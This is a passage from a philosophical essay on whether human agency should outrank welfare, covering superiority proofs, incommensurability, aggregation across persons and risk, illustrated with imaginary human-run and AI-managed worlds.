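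Tippit also describes a model by the economist Timur Kuran, in which a person can break a moral rule if she gains enough, but feels guilty for it. She may feel guilty even when she could not have satisfied all her values. Many people expect the same of a decent official who has to restrict someone's liberty in an emergency. Such a model can describe a person's conscience without showing that her conscience is right.

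The fixed minimum gives the threshold function a difficulty of its own. Suppose a government wants to make ten changes that each take away 0.01 of agency. If it makes them separately, each needs a gain of more than 21.5, or more than 215 in total. If it combines them in a single law that takes away 0.10, the law needs a gain of just over 35. The government can therefore pass the test much more easily by bundling its measures, even though the total loss of agency is the same. To prevent this, we would need a rule for what counts as one infringement.

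K and m are also no easier to justify than λ was. Writing them down lets us check whether someone applies the same standard to terrorism as to seat belts, which is useful in court, but it doesn't show that K should be 20 rather than 40. Alexander could fairly say that the choice is still arbitrary and the formula only makes it visible.

Moore's distinction between preventing horrors and making people well off would require another number: the welfare level at which people no longer live in terrible conditions and further gains stop counting. If all gains in welfare count, moving people from the human-run world to the small-loss world gains 90 and takes away 0.01, which easily passes the threshold of 21.5. If only gains up to a level of 20 count, the rise from 10 to 20 contributes a gain of just 10, and the constraint forbids the move. If gains up to 50 count, the gain is 40 and the move is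 permissible again. Two people who agree about the value of agency and every figure in the table of worlds could therefore still disagree about whether to make the change, because they disagree about whether people in the human-run world live in terrible conditions or are merely poor.

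## Can agency outrank welfare without a sharp break between them?

Many people want something between lexical priority and a finite weight. They would give up a little agency for a large gain in welfare, but they would not give up most of it, however large the gain. The philosopher James Griffin defended a ranking of this kind in 1986. He thought that enough of a higher good could outrank any amount of a lower one, even though people could reasonably trade away small amounts of the higher good. In an example that Arrhenius quotes, Griffin found it plausible that a fifty-year life with satisfying relationships, great beauty and real accomplishment is better than a life of any length with only slightly more simple pleasure than pain.

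Griffin wanted weak superiority without strong superiority. One good is weakly superior to another if enough units of it are better than any amount of the other, and strongly superior if a single unit is enough. Suppose a unit of agency is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. On a view like Griffin's, a gain in welfare might make up for losing one unit, but no gain would make up for losing, say, seventy. He also denied that this depended on the lower good becoming less valuable as it accumulates, holding that some goods "even remaining constant, cannot add up to some other value".

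### How small trades add up

Griffin's hope conflicts with three principles that seem harmless. Completeness means that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Weak Independence means that if one thing is at least as good as another, replacing the second with the first never makes a larger collection worse. For example, if a concert is at least as good as a dinner, replacing the dinner with the concert does not make anyone's week worse, whatever else the week contains.

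Cato (2026) proves in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that these principles rule out Griffin's position for any two goods. For example, suppose that seventy units of agency, the gap between the human-run and AI-managed worlds, are better than any amount of welfare, but that one unit is not. By completeness, some amount of welfare, say 5 units, must be at least as good as one unit of agency.

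1. Start with two units of agency and replace one of them with 5 units of welfare. By Weak Independence, the result is at least as good as what we started with.
2. Replace the other unit of agency in the same way, which leaves 10 units of welfare. By transitivity, 10 units of welfare are at least as good as two units of agency.
3. Now start with three units of agency. Replace two of them with 10 units of welfare and the third with 5. So 15 units of welfare are at least as good as three units of agency.
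4. Continue until there are seventy units of agency. By then, 350 units of welfare are at least as good as all seventy.

This contradicts the assumption that seventy units of agency are better than any amount of welfare. Anyone who accepts the three principles must therefore accept either that enough welfare makes up for losing 0.70 of agency or that no amount makes up for losing 0.01.

Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, had already derived the collapse from a stronger principle, Independence, which adds the converse of Weak Independence. The converse says that if a replacement never makes a collection worse, the new part must be at least as good as the old one. This rules out a collection so good that improving one of its parts makes no difference. Someone who believed in such collections could have kept Griffin's hope by rejecting Independence, but doing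 so would not avoid Cato's proof.

The proof does not assume that we can measure goods and add them up, so it applies to much more than the formula V = W + λA. It also explains why raising λ never produced a view between the two structures. Small trades add up to large ones as long as each replacement has the same effect whatever else people have.

### From conscience to toothpaste

The same reasoning applies to rankings of freedoms. One such ranking runs from freedom of conscience, through freedom to publish political opinions and the freedom to choose one's occupation, where to live, one's doctor and one's clothes, down to the choice between two brands of toothpaste. One unit is a year of having the freedom. Many defenders of liberty would say that one year of freedom of conscience is better than any number of years of choosing one's toothpaste.

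Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, proved that if this is right and the three principles hold, then some freedom on the list must be strongly superior to the very next one. To see why, suppose that ten years of each freedom are always at least as good as one year of the freedom before it. The list has six steps, so a million years of choosing toothpaste would be at least as good as one year of freedom of conscience. Replacing ten with larger numbers would still give a finite number of years, because the product of six finite numbers is finite. Cato's stronger result shows that there must be such a break even if freedom of conscience is only weakly superior to the choice of toothpaste.

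The break looks stranger with more steps. If freedom of conscience shrinks by one minor restriction at a time until almost nothing is left, then at some point one year without the next restriction would have to be better than any number of years with it.

Rawls accepts such a break at the edge of his list of basic liberties. The objection that this edge is arbitrary applies beyond his list, because anyone who accepts the three principles and ranks conscience above any amount of trivial choice needs an edge somewhere. The best defence is to put it where something of a different kind disappears. Griffin suggested the point where people can no longer appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish anything beyond staying alive. For freedoms, it might be the point where people can no longer question and change their aims. But Jensen notes that Griffin's suggestion makes even the smallest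 amount of a superior good better than any amount of the inferior ones. If the ability to change one's aims is superior in this way, the smallest remaining amount of it outweighs every possible gain in welfare, and the objection about tiny losses applies again.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also showed how to avoid a strong break by giving up Weak Independence. Their artificial example has three goods, which could be three of the freedoms. Suppose a first year of freedom of conscience is worth 5, a first year of choosing one's occupation 3, and a first year of choosing toothpaste 2. Each further year of the same freedom adds half as much as the year before.

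| Freedom | One year | Two years | Three years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Occupation | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Toothpaste | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One year of freedom of conscience is better than any number of years of choosing toothpaste, because it has a value of 5 and the total value of choosing toothpaste cannot exceed 4. But three years of choosing an occupation are better than one year of freedom of conscience, and three years of choosing toothpaste are better than one year of choosing an occupation. So freedom of conscience is strongly superior to choosing toothpaste, although it is not strongly superior to choosing an occupation, nor is choosing an occupation strongly superior to choosing toothpaste.

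A milder break remains, because two years of freedom of conscience are worth 7.5, more than any number of years of choosing an occupation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that such a break is unavoidable if completeness and transitivity hold. Whenever the first item in a sequence is weakly superior to the last, some item is weakly superior to the one right after it, whether or not Weak Independence is true.

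Rabinowicz and Arrhenius draw different conclusions from this result. As Jensen reports, Rabinowicz accepts that one good can be weakly superior to another that is only marginally worse. Arrhenius takes the result as a reason to doubt that one good is ever superior to another when a series of small steps connects them. Jensen's own work supports Rabinowicz's view, because it shows that weak superiority depends on how quickly extra units lose value and need not reflect a large difference between the goods. This makes it easier to believe that freedom is weakly superior to welfare, but it also makes that claim less significant.

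### Options that nobody can rank

A defender of Griffin might reject completeness instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Slightly improving the legal career does not settle the choice, just as one more unit of welfare did not settle the choice between the human-run and AI-managed worlds. Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

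Raz also considered a person who is indignant when someone offers her money to leave her husband for a month. In his view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He did not think that companionship is worth more than money, because then everyone who chose money would be acting against reason. Similarly, a citizen's refusal to put a price on her vote could express her commitment to self-government without implying that the vote outranks every gain in welfare.

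Ruth Chang, a philosopher of practical reason, thinks many hard cases involve a fourth way of comparing things, besides better, worse and equal. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but they still seem comparable. Chang says they are "on a par".

One of Chang's arguments for this relation can be adapted to the human-run and AI-managed worlds. Suppose welfare in the AI-managed world starts at 9 and rises one unit at a time to 100. At 9, the human-run world is better in both respects, so the two are comparable. Chang (2021), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If so, the worlds are still comparable at 100, and if neither is better and they are not equal,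 they must be on a par. However, the trouble with the list of freedoms also came from assuming that small steps never make a big difference, so a critic may doubt Chang's principle too.

Giving up completeness does allow large losses of agency to be decisive when small ones are not. Consider this rule:

X is better than Y if it has at least 0.02 more agency, or if it is at least as good as Y in both agency and welfare and better in one. Otherwise, neither is better and they are not equal.

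The earlier attempt treated gaps smaller than 0.02 as ties, which led to a circle among three worlds. This rule avoids the circle by leaving worlds separated by such a gap unranked instead of tied. It satisfies transitivity and Weak Independence. Under it, a loss of 0.02 in agency outweighs any gain in welfare, but a loss of 0.01 does not.

But the rule never lets a gain in welfare outweigh even the smallest loss of agency. The small-loss world has ten times the welfare of the human-run world and is still not better. Griffin wanted people to be able to make such trades, but accepting any such trade makes Cato's proof work again. The proof needs completeness only to establish that some amount of welfare is at least as good as one unit of agency. Anyone who accepts a trade has already granted that, and the remaining steps use only transitivity and Weak Independence. In *Weak Superiority, Imprecise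 Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Jensen (2020) similarly concludes that adding Derek Parfit's "imprecise equality", a relation much like parity, does not stop Parfit's view from collapsing into a much stronger one.

Unranked options also make it hard to choose well over time. If people may choose either of two unranked worlds, they could move from the human-run world to the small-loss world, and then to a version of the human-run world where welfare is 9 instead of 10. Both moves would be permissible, but people would end up with less welfare than at the start and no more agency. The philosopher John Broome replies that this isn't irrational if people disown their first choice when they make the second. That may excuse them, but they would still be worse off.

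### When small improvements make things worse

Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher best known for questioning transitivity, describes in *Rethinking the Good* (2014) two questions put to thousands of people in lecture audiences. The first asks whether it is better to suffer a pain for some time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone prefers the shorter pain. The second compares two versions of a very long life. In one, a person gets fifteen mosquito bites a month and also suffers two years of torture, which she later forgets. In the other, she gets sixteen bites a month and no torture. By Temkin's estimate, well over 95 percent of people prefer the extra bite, however long the life lasts.

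These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. We can start with the torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and much longer, until it is no worse at any moment than an extra mosquito bite. If each change makes the life worse, the life with torture must be better than the life with the extra bite.

Someone who gives up the transitivity of "better than" can keep everything Griffin wanted. Each exchange of 0.01 of agency for welfare might be an improvement, even though the result of seventy exchanges is worse than the starting point. This fits the common worry that people could lose control of their lives through a series of reasonable concessions. But it would also mean that people could reach that worse result without making a mistake at any step.

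Without transitivity, ordinary decisions would become unreliable too. Temkin points out that a person choosing among seven cars usually compares two, rejects the worse one and compares the other with the next. If "better than" isn't transitive, a car she rejected early might be better than the one she buys. Similarly, a society's choice among possible futures could depend on the order in which it considered them.

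Temkin used to argue that these cases refute transitivity, but now says only that we must give up at least one of the conflicting beliefs. Jensen (2008), in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that one of Temkin's cases appeals to two conflicting notions of aggregation, which seems a likelier source of the conflict than a failure of transitivity. People let extra time in pain add up when they answer the first question, but in the second they refuse to let any number of mosquito bites add up to torture. Revising one of these judgements would disturb far less of our practical reasoning than giving up transitivity.

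### A ceiling on what welfare can add

The remaining option is to deny Weak Independence by letting each extra unit of welfare count for less than the one before. A simple formula that does this is

V = 100W / (W + 10) + 100A

The first term is 0 when welfare is 0, reaches 50 when welfare is 10, and approaches 100 without reaching it as welfare grows. Agency has a finite weight of 100.

The human-run world scores 50 + 80 = 130. The AI-managed world scores about 90.9 + 10 = 100.9, and however high its welfare rose, its score would stay below 110, so it could never overtake the human-run world. With the same weight of 100 but no ceiling on welfare, the AI-managed world won by 110 to 90. The small-loss world scores 169.9, well above the human-run world, so a large gain in welfare can still outweigh a tiny loss of agency under the capped formula.

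The next table starts from the human-run world and shows how high welfare would have to rise to make up for different losses of agency.

| Agency lost | Welfare needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.4 |
| 0.10 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 90 |
| 0.49 | 990 |
| 0.50 or more | no amount is enough |

The welfare gain needed to outweigh a loss of agency rises steadily and without limit as the loss approaches 0.50, so it never jumps from a modest amount to infinity. This is the pattern Griffin hoped for.

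The formula violates Weak Independence because the value of a unit of welfare depends on how much welfare people already have. An extra 0.01 of agency always adds 1 point. One more unit of welfare adds about 2.4 points when welfare is 10, which is better than the extra agency, but only about 0.08 points when welfare is 100, which is worse. Each replacement in Cato's proof therefore requires more welfare than the one before. Starting from the human-run world, more welfare could make up for the loss of 0.01 of agency forty-nine times, but no amount could make up for the fiftieth loss.

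Jensen proved that a ceiling is also necessary if the ranking is complete, transitive and can be represented with numbers. Whenever one good is weakly but not strongly superior to another, the total value of the lower good has an upper limit. Griffin was therefore wrong to claim that the lower good could keep its full value as more of it was added.

A ceiling would also rescue Rawls's abandoned argument from economic growth, which failed because welfare could keep adding value without limit. Under the capped formula, extra welfare could compensate people with welfare of 10 for any loss of agency below 0.50, but people with welfare of 100 only for losses below about 0.09. If welfare in the human-run world were 2 instead of 10, that world would score 96.7 and the AI-managed world would be better. The capped formula favours welfare for very badly off people and agency for comfortable ones, without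 the fixed line Rawls drew at "reasonably favorable conditions".

So asking which good is superior may be misleading unless we say where people start. Broome and Rabinowicz define superiority relative to a starting point in an appendix to the paper by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. Food may matter more than entertainment to people who are hungry but less to people who are well fed. Under the capped formula, people in the AI-managed world would gain more from an extra 0.10 of agency than from any further increase in welfare. In the human-run world, agency can rise by only 0.20, which adds 20 points, while raising welfare from 10 to 40 adds 30.

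### What the ceiling does to suffering

The ceiling is hard to justify except by the conclusions it produces, such as that a tiny chance of enormous welfare cannot dominate a decision. W measures welfare itself, after allowing for how much people enjoy what they buy, so the hundredth unit does a person as much good as the tenth. The fact that money matters less to the rich therefore doesn't support a ceiling. Jensen makes a similar objection to a ceiling on the value of adding people at a given level of welfare. If two people are equally well off, concern for their good gives us no reason to count one for more than the other.

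The consequences are worst when people are suffering. Suppose welfare is 100 for everyone, and a disease reduces it to 0 for a tenth of the population. Average welfare falls to 90, and the first term of the formula drops from 90.9 to 90. That is a smaller loss than the loss from reducing agency by 0.01. If the only cure required a restriction that reduced everyone's agency by 0.01, the formula would rank leaving the disease untreated above curing it.

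We could apply the ceiling to each person's welfare before taking the average. The disease would then lower the average by about 9.1 points, as much as losing 0.09 of agency, and the cure would be worth the restriction. But this does not help people whose lives are worse than nothing. The formula divides by zero when welfare is −10, so we need a separate rule for misery. If we give misery a floor that mirrors the ceiling on happiness, a life at −100 counts as −90.9 and a life at −200 as −95.2, so moving everyone from −100 to −200 would matter less than losing 0.05 of agency.

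A more humane version would limit how much happiness can count, but not how much suffering can. If each unit of welfare below zero counted for 10 points, the formula's rate near zero, then raising everyone from −200 to −100 would be worth 1,000 points, while all the agency in the world is worth only 100. On this view, no amount of happiness could make up for losing most of one's agency, but relief from terrible suffering could. This resembles Moore's distinction between preventing horrors and making people very well off, and it is easier to accept than a limit on how much suffering can matter. But it gives up the claim that agency is superior to welfare as a whole.

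## How should losses and gains be added across many people?

In each of the four imaginary worlds, everyone has the same agency and the same welfare. In practice, one group often loses agency while another gains welfare. A dam, for example, may force a few hundred villagers from their homes and bring cheap power to millions of other people. Whether agency has lexical priority or a finite weight, ranking outcomes like these requires a rule for combining one person's losses with other people's gains.

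The simplest rule is to add up everyone's agency, add up everyone's welfare and compare the totals. Suppose one person loses 0.01 of agency and eight billion others each gain 90 units of welfare. Under lexical priority, this makes the world worse, because total agency has fallen by 0.01. Using averages instead of totals gives the same result, since average agency also falls, by about a trillionth.

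A finite weight can have the opposite problem, because small welfare gains to enough people can outweigh a few people's total loss of agency. If λ is 150 and ten people fall from 0.80 to 0 in agency, the loss is equivalent to 10 × 0.80 × 150 = 1,200 units of welfare. A welfare gain of 0.01 for each of 120,001 other people adds up to slightly more. If those people started with welfare of 10, each of their lives would be only 0.1% better, yet the world as a whole would count as better with ten people under someone else's complete control. Multiplying λ by a hundred would only raise the number of people who need to benefit to about 12 million.

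Giving lexical priority to total agency does not protect those ten people either. Suppose one person loses all 0.80 of her agency and a thousand others gain 0.001 each. Total agency rises by 0.20, so the change counts as an improvement, however much she suffers. We could avoid adding by ranking worlds by the agency of the person who has least. But then cutting everyone else from 0.80 to 0.50 would be an improvement if it raised the worst-off person from 0.10 to 0.11.

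### The separateness of persons

Nozick defended side constraints by appealing to the separateness of persons, the fact that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore this fact. Scanlon (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that Rawls thought utilitarians replace impartial concern for each individual with concern for an impersonal total. The total would matter to a spectator who felt everyone's pleasures and pains as his own, but no such person exists.

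People often use this objection to defend liberty against welfare, but it applies to adding up any good across people. It counts as much against taking away one person's agency to increase the agency of a thousand others by 0.001 each as it does against taking it away to make them slightly happier.

It is also unclear whether the objection concerns which outcomes are better or only what we may do to bring them about. Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, separates these questions and argues that refusing to add up gains and losses when judging outcomes is untenable. Temkin (2009) suggests that talk of separate individuals may have led some people to confuse compensation with moral balancing. If a lifeboat crew rescues five people and cannot reach a sixth, the survivors' lives do not compensate the person who drowned, but most people still think this outcome is better than one survivor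 and five deaths.

### Jones and the World Cup

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to avoid adding up losses and gains across people. His view, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People may object only on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints cannot be combined into a large one.

In Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage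 and jokes that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

Scanlon originally reached this verdict by comparing Jones with one viewer at a time, and no single viewer loses anything nearly as bad as Jones's pain. The same method handles both cases that were problems for adding up losses and gains. A person who would lose 0.01 of agency has a weak complaint compared with anyone who would gain 90 units of welfare, unless we already accept lexical priority within a single life. A person who would lose all her agency has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would gain 0.01 of welfare.

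But pairwise comparison cannot explain why a rescuer should free five captives instead of one, since each of the five has the same complaint as the one. Scanlon now considers this a serious mistake, both because it conflicts with common sense and because it lets the rescuer ignore four of the five, when contractualists are supposed to take everyone's reasons into account.

In the revised view, equal reasons counterbalance each other. One captive's reason to be freed counterbalances that of one of the five, leaving the other four. Many weaker reasons can also counterbalance a stronger one, but only if they are relevant to the decision. Relevance depends partly on the relationship between the people involved. When a television company schedules routine maintenance, it should consider how many viewers it will disappoint, because it has led them to expect a broadcast. But it should not count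 their disappointment against rescuing Jones.

Scanlon admits he has no general account of relevance or of how many lesser burdens outweigh a greater one. The revision therefore leaves open how many people's poverty or illness could justify one person's loss of agency. It suggests that the answer may depend on who takes the agency away and what they owe the person who loses it, as well as on the size of the loss.

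### Enough headaches

Alastair Norcross defends consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and he accepts the conclusion that Scanlon wanted to avoid. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Norcross argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death, so a consequentialist must allow killing an innocent person to prevent that many headaches. The argument moves from headaches through sprained and broken ankles to mutilation and death. It resembles the list of freedoms that ran from conscience to toothpaste, except that each step adds more people instead of more years.

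To make the conclusion less shocking, Norcross compares it to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, but most people do not think the government has a duty to impose it. They seem to accept that greater convenience for millions can outweigh some deaths. Anyone who replies that the limit should be 50 faces the same question about limits of 40 and 30, and about a ban on private cars.

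One possible difference is that nobody knows in advance who will die on the roads. Norcross imagines a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York. Having them identified and killed would be as terrible as bombing the whole city without learning their names. Some road victims also never accepted the risk in exchange for faster travel, including children and people who die from the extra pollution without ever going near a car. Norcross also considers the difference between killing people and letting them die, but argues that it would settle the matter only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die.

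Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the comparison dubious and argues that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, holds that a good life is lexically superior to relief from headaches. The speed limit is also a poor test of how agency compares with welfare, because both goods are at stake on both sides. A lower limit slightly restricts what millions of drivers may do, while a fatal crash ends someone's agency as well as her happiness.

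Still, Norcross's reasoning also applies to agency. If enough small gains in welfare outweigh a small loss of agency, and enough small losses of agency outweigh one large loss, such as someone's lifelong confinement, then enough small gains in welfare outweigh that confinement. A defender of lexical priority can reject the first premise, but if she adds up agency across people, she has to accept the second. She must then still allow the confinement when it gives enough other people a trivial amount of extra freedom.

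The ceiling on welfare from the previous section does not prevent this either, because it limits the points from welfare within each life but not the total across lives. If we apply the capped formula to each person in the human-run world and add the results, someone who loses 0.70 of agency loses 70 points, which no gain in her own welfare could make up for. But one extra unit of welfare for someone else adds about 2.4 points. Thirty such people gain 71 points between them, which outweighs her loss.

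We could put a ceiling on the total instead. In an example from Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the first person's headache counts as −1, a second brings the total to −1½ and a third to −1¾. The total never reaches −2, so a death that counts as −2 is worse than any number of headaches. But the third headache counts for only a quarter as much as the first. Smith notes that this approach values different people's well-being differently, which is also why Jensen objected to a ceiling on the value of adding people.

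### Counting only claims of comparable strength

Many people want numbers to matter in some cases but not in others. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) defends a rule of this kind for health care. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would benefit and the worse off she would otherwise be. We should add up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and then satisfy the group of claims with the largest total. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving one life, but preventing headaches cannot, however many people have them.

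Voorhoeve's test for which claims count starts from the idea that people may favour themselves to some extent. A person's claim is relevant if she could permissibly put herself first when choosing between meeting her own need and a stranger's. For example, she may use her own resources to save herself from paraplegia even if a stranger will die as a result, but she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a headache.

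Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9 percent gave this combination of answers about paraplegia and headaches. Of the rest, 31.2 percent thought that no number of people with either condition could take priority over a life, and 4.1 percent thought that a large enough number with either condition could. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey shows that the rule has some appeal but not how common that appeal is among the public.

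Voorhoeve does not apply the rule to agency, but the test extends to it naturally. A person surely could not permissibly keep a small luxury instead of freeing a stranger from lifelong confinement, so no number of people who want small luxuries could justify leaving the stranger confined. But she surely could cure her own agonising illness instead of saving a stranger from a minor restriction on where he may park. Her welfare claim is so much stronger than his agency claim that his is not relevant to hers, so no number of drivers with the same complaint could outweigh it.

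The test therefore protects people from serious losses of either good, and it gives little support to lexical priority for agency. To use it, we also need a way to compare the two goods. If λ is 150, a loss of 0.70 in agency is as bad as a loss of 105 units of welfare. If, for illustration, a claim must be at least a fifth as strong as its strongest rival to count, then six people who would each gain 21 units outweigh that loss, but eight billion people who would each gain 20 do not. Voorhoeve could reply that no exact fraction separates relevant claims from irrelevant ones. But even if the boundary is vague, a small difference in what each person gains can determine whether billions of people count at all.

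The rule also concerns whom we should help when natural causes threaten people. A government that confines someone to benefit others causes the harm itself and may need a stronger justification than a government that fails to free her.

### Three rescues that go wrong

In *Always Aggregate*, Joe Horton argues that any rule for adding only some claims leads to unacceptable results, and recommends always adding them (Horton, 2018). Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* sets out one of the clearest cases, using Horton's figures. Suppose saving twenty arms takes priority over saving one life, and saving twenty fingers takes priority over saving one arm, but no number of fingers takes priority over a life. A rescuer knows she will face three choices, each involving different people.

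| Day | First option | Second option | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

By following the rule every day, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had chosen the first option every day, she would have saved twice as many of each. A legislature could do the same with agency and welfare. If it followed the rule on every bill, it could leave fewer people free, fewer healthy and fewer comfortable than if it had voted the other way each time.

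Wu replies that each choice in a series can be right even if their combined result isn't. Perhaps you must accept one extra second of great pain whenever this spares a hundred people an hour of it. It doesn't follow that morality can require you to suffer for decades, even though enough of those seconds add up to decades. This shows that the principle behind Horton's objection has exceptions. But the exception in Wu's example is explained by a limit on how much morality can demand of you. The rescuer gives up nothing for herself by choosing differently, so that limit doesn't apply to her.

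James Hart (not the Hart who criticised Rawls) offers another explanation in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024). Claims interact, so a lost finger may count when it competes with a lost arm but not when it competes with a death. We therefore can't predict the right choice for a large group by combining the right choices for smaller groups, just as we can't predict which football team will win by comparing the players one by one.

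James Hart concedes that some versions of the rule are indefensible. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two wards. One has a dying man, and the other has a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The hospital chooses the man. Then a hundred people who will each lose a limb join his ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other. On some versions, the hospital should now switch to the other ward, because the five limbs outweigh the man's life and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs. Hart thinks we should reject any version with this result.

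Even the better versions are hard to use for ranking whole worlds. On Wu's figures, saving twenty arms takes priority over saving one life, saving 400 fingers takes priority over saving twenty arms, and saving one life takes priority over saving 400 fingers. If these priorities determined which outcome was better, the ranking would be circular. A defender can avoid this by using the rule only to decide whom to help, but would then need another way to judge whether a world with more agency is better than one with more welfare.

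### When one world has more people

Adding also makes population size matter. If lexical priority applies to total agency, the AI-managed world is better than the human-run world if it has more than eight times as many people, because each of them has an eighth as much agency. This resembles what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain, anyone who maximises total welfare must prefer a large enough population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with excellent lives. Giving priority to total agency creates the same problem for agency.

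With a finite weight, the ranking in this case is even more sensitive to population size. At a weight of 150, the human-run world scores 130 per person and the AI-managed world 115, so the AI-managed world has the higher total if its population is just over 13 percent larger.

Using average agency removes this advantage of size, but average agency would fall slightly if the human-run world gained one person with agency of 0.79. Under lexical priority, that would make the world worse, even if the new person were very happy and everyone else's welfare rose.

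### Is self-government one good or many?

Collective agency raises a further problem even when both worlds have the same number of people. A country has one parliament and one constitution, but millions of people live under them. If the country loses its self-government, we could count one large loss or a loss for each citizen.

Suppose we count self-government once and give it a fixed value of 9,000 units of welfare. Moving from the human-run world to the AI-governed one gives each person 90 more units. In a village of 50 people, the total gain is 4,500 units, so self-government is worth keeping. With 100 people, the gain equals the value of self-government, and with more people it is larger. For eight billion people, the gain is 720 billion units, which is 80 million times the value of self-government. A higher fixed value only raises the population at which the welfare gain outweighs self-government.

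If we count each person's share instead, population cancels out. Each of N people loses 0.30 of agency and gains 90 units of welfare, so the AI-governed world is better when

90N > 0.30λN

Dividing both sides by N gives a break-even rate of 300, whatever the size of the society. The formula V = W + λA measures agency and welfare per person, so it already counts self-government for each person. Adding a separate value for the society as a whole would count self-government twice.

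The choice makes no difference under lexical priority, but it may matter more than the choice of λ if agency has a finite weight.

One reason to count self-government once, rather than once per person, is that nobody can have it alone. A group either governs itself or does not. Another reason is that counting it per person makes India's self-government thousands of times as valuable as Iceland's, although many people think a small nation has as much right to run its own affairs as a large one. But equal rights do not require equal value. We can believe that nobody may conquer Iceland and still think more people would lose something if India lost its independence.

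Another argument for a fixed value is based on influence. Each person has about a hundredth of the power to make a collective decision in a society of a hundred people, and about an eight-billionth in a society of eight billion. If a person's share in self-government is worth only as much as her influence, each share is worth less as the population grows, but the total stays the same. Counting people separately would then give the same result as counting self-government once.

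To avoid that result, someone who counts per person has to say that self-government gives each citizen more than a small fraction of control. One possible further benefit is standing, as Cass describes it. A citizen whose society governs itself has an equal place in making its rules and no master above her, and sharing this standing with many others does not give her less of it. Clean air is similar, since each person in a city can breathe it without reducing its value to her neighbours. The surveys on free elections give this answer some support, because many people value elections highly although a single vote hardly ever decides one. They may have had better government in mind as well as standing, but they can hardly have been valuing their own influence on the result.

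Contractualists have a further reason to count losses and gains per person, because they allow only individuals to object to a principle. Scanlon doubts that "the aggregate of all persons", John Stuart Mill's phrase, has a good of its own. If it does not, losing self-government matters because of what each citizen loses, and a fixed value for the nation would not represent a good for anyone. A defender of the fixed value could answer that some things, such as a language or an ancient forest, may be worth preserving apart from what they do for anyone.

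She could also combine the two methods, adding 9,000 for the shared good to the sum of what each person loses. But in a world of eight billion people, the shared good would add only about a millionth of a unit of welfare per person. Unless its value grew with the population, the total would depend almost entirely on how much self-government matters to each person.

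## What does each view advise when outcomes are uncertain?

The scores of the four imaginary worlds are certain, but governments and voters rarely know exactly what a choice will do to people's agency and welfare. Under lexical priority, no gain in welfare is worth a loss of agency, but this leaves open whether a gain could be worth a small risk of such a loss. Huemer considers three answers and finds serious faults in all of them.

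One answer is that any risk counts, however small, but this would rule out almost everything people do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts can never be completely certain that a defendant is guilty, so if her rule covered every risk of punishing the innocent, no court could punish anyone. Similarly, a society that put agency first in this way would have to reject a medicine that would raise everyone's welfare from 10 to 100 but had a one-in-a-billion chance of permanently dulling people's judgement.

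The opposite answer is that the priority applies only when a loss of agency is certain. It would then almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. A government could take a gamble that was 99.9 percent likely to leave people with no say over their lives if the gain in welfare was large enough.

A compromise is to set a limit on the probability that people will lose agency. A large enough benefit can justify a risk below the limit, but nothing can justify a risk above it. Threshold deontologists also set a limit, but theirs is on how much harm can result from following a constraint before breaking it becomes permissible.

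### Two gambles under a 10 percent limit

Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a country is considering a defence treaty and an emergency-powers law. Each would make people much better off, but each carries an independent 6 percent risk that they permanently lose their self-government. The country may adopt either measure alone but not both, because the chance that self-government survives both is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, which leaves about an 11.6 percent chance of losing it.

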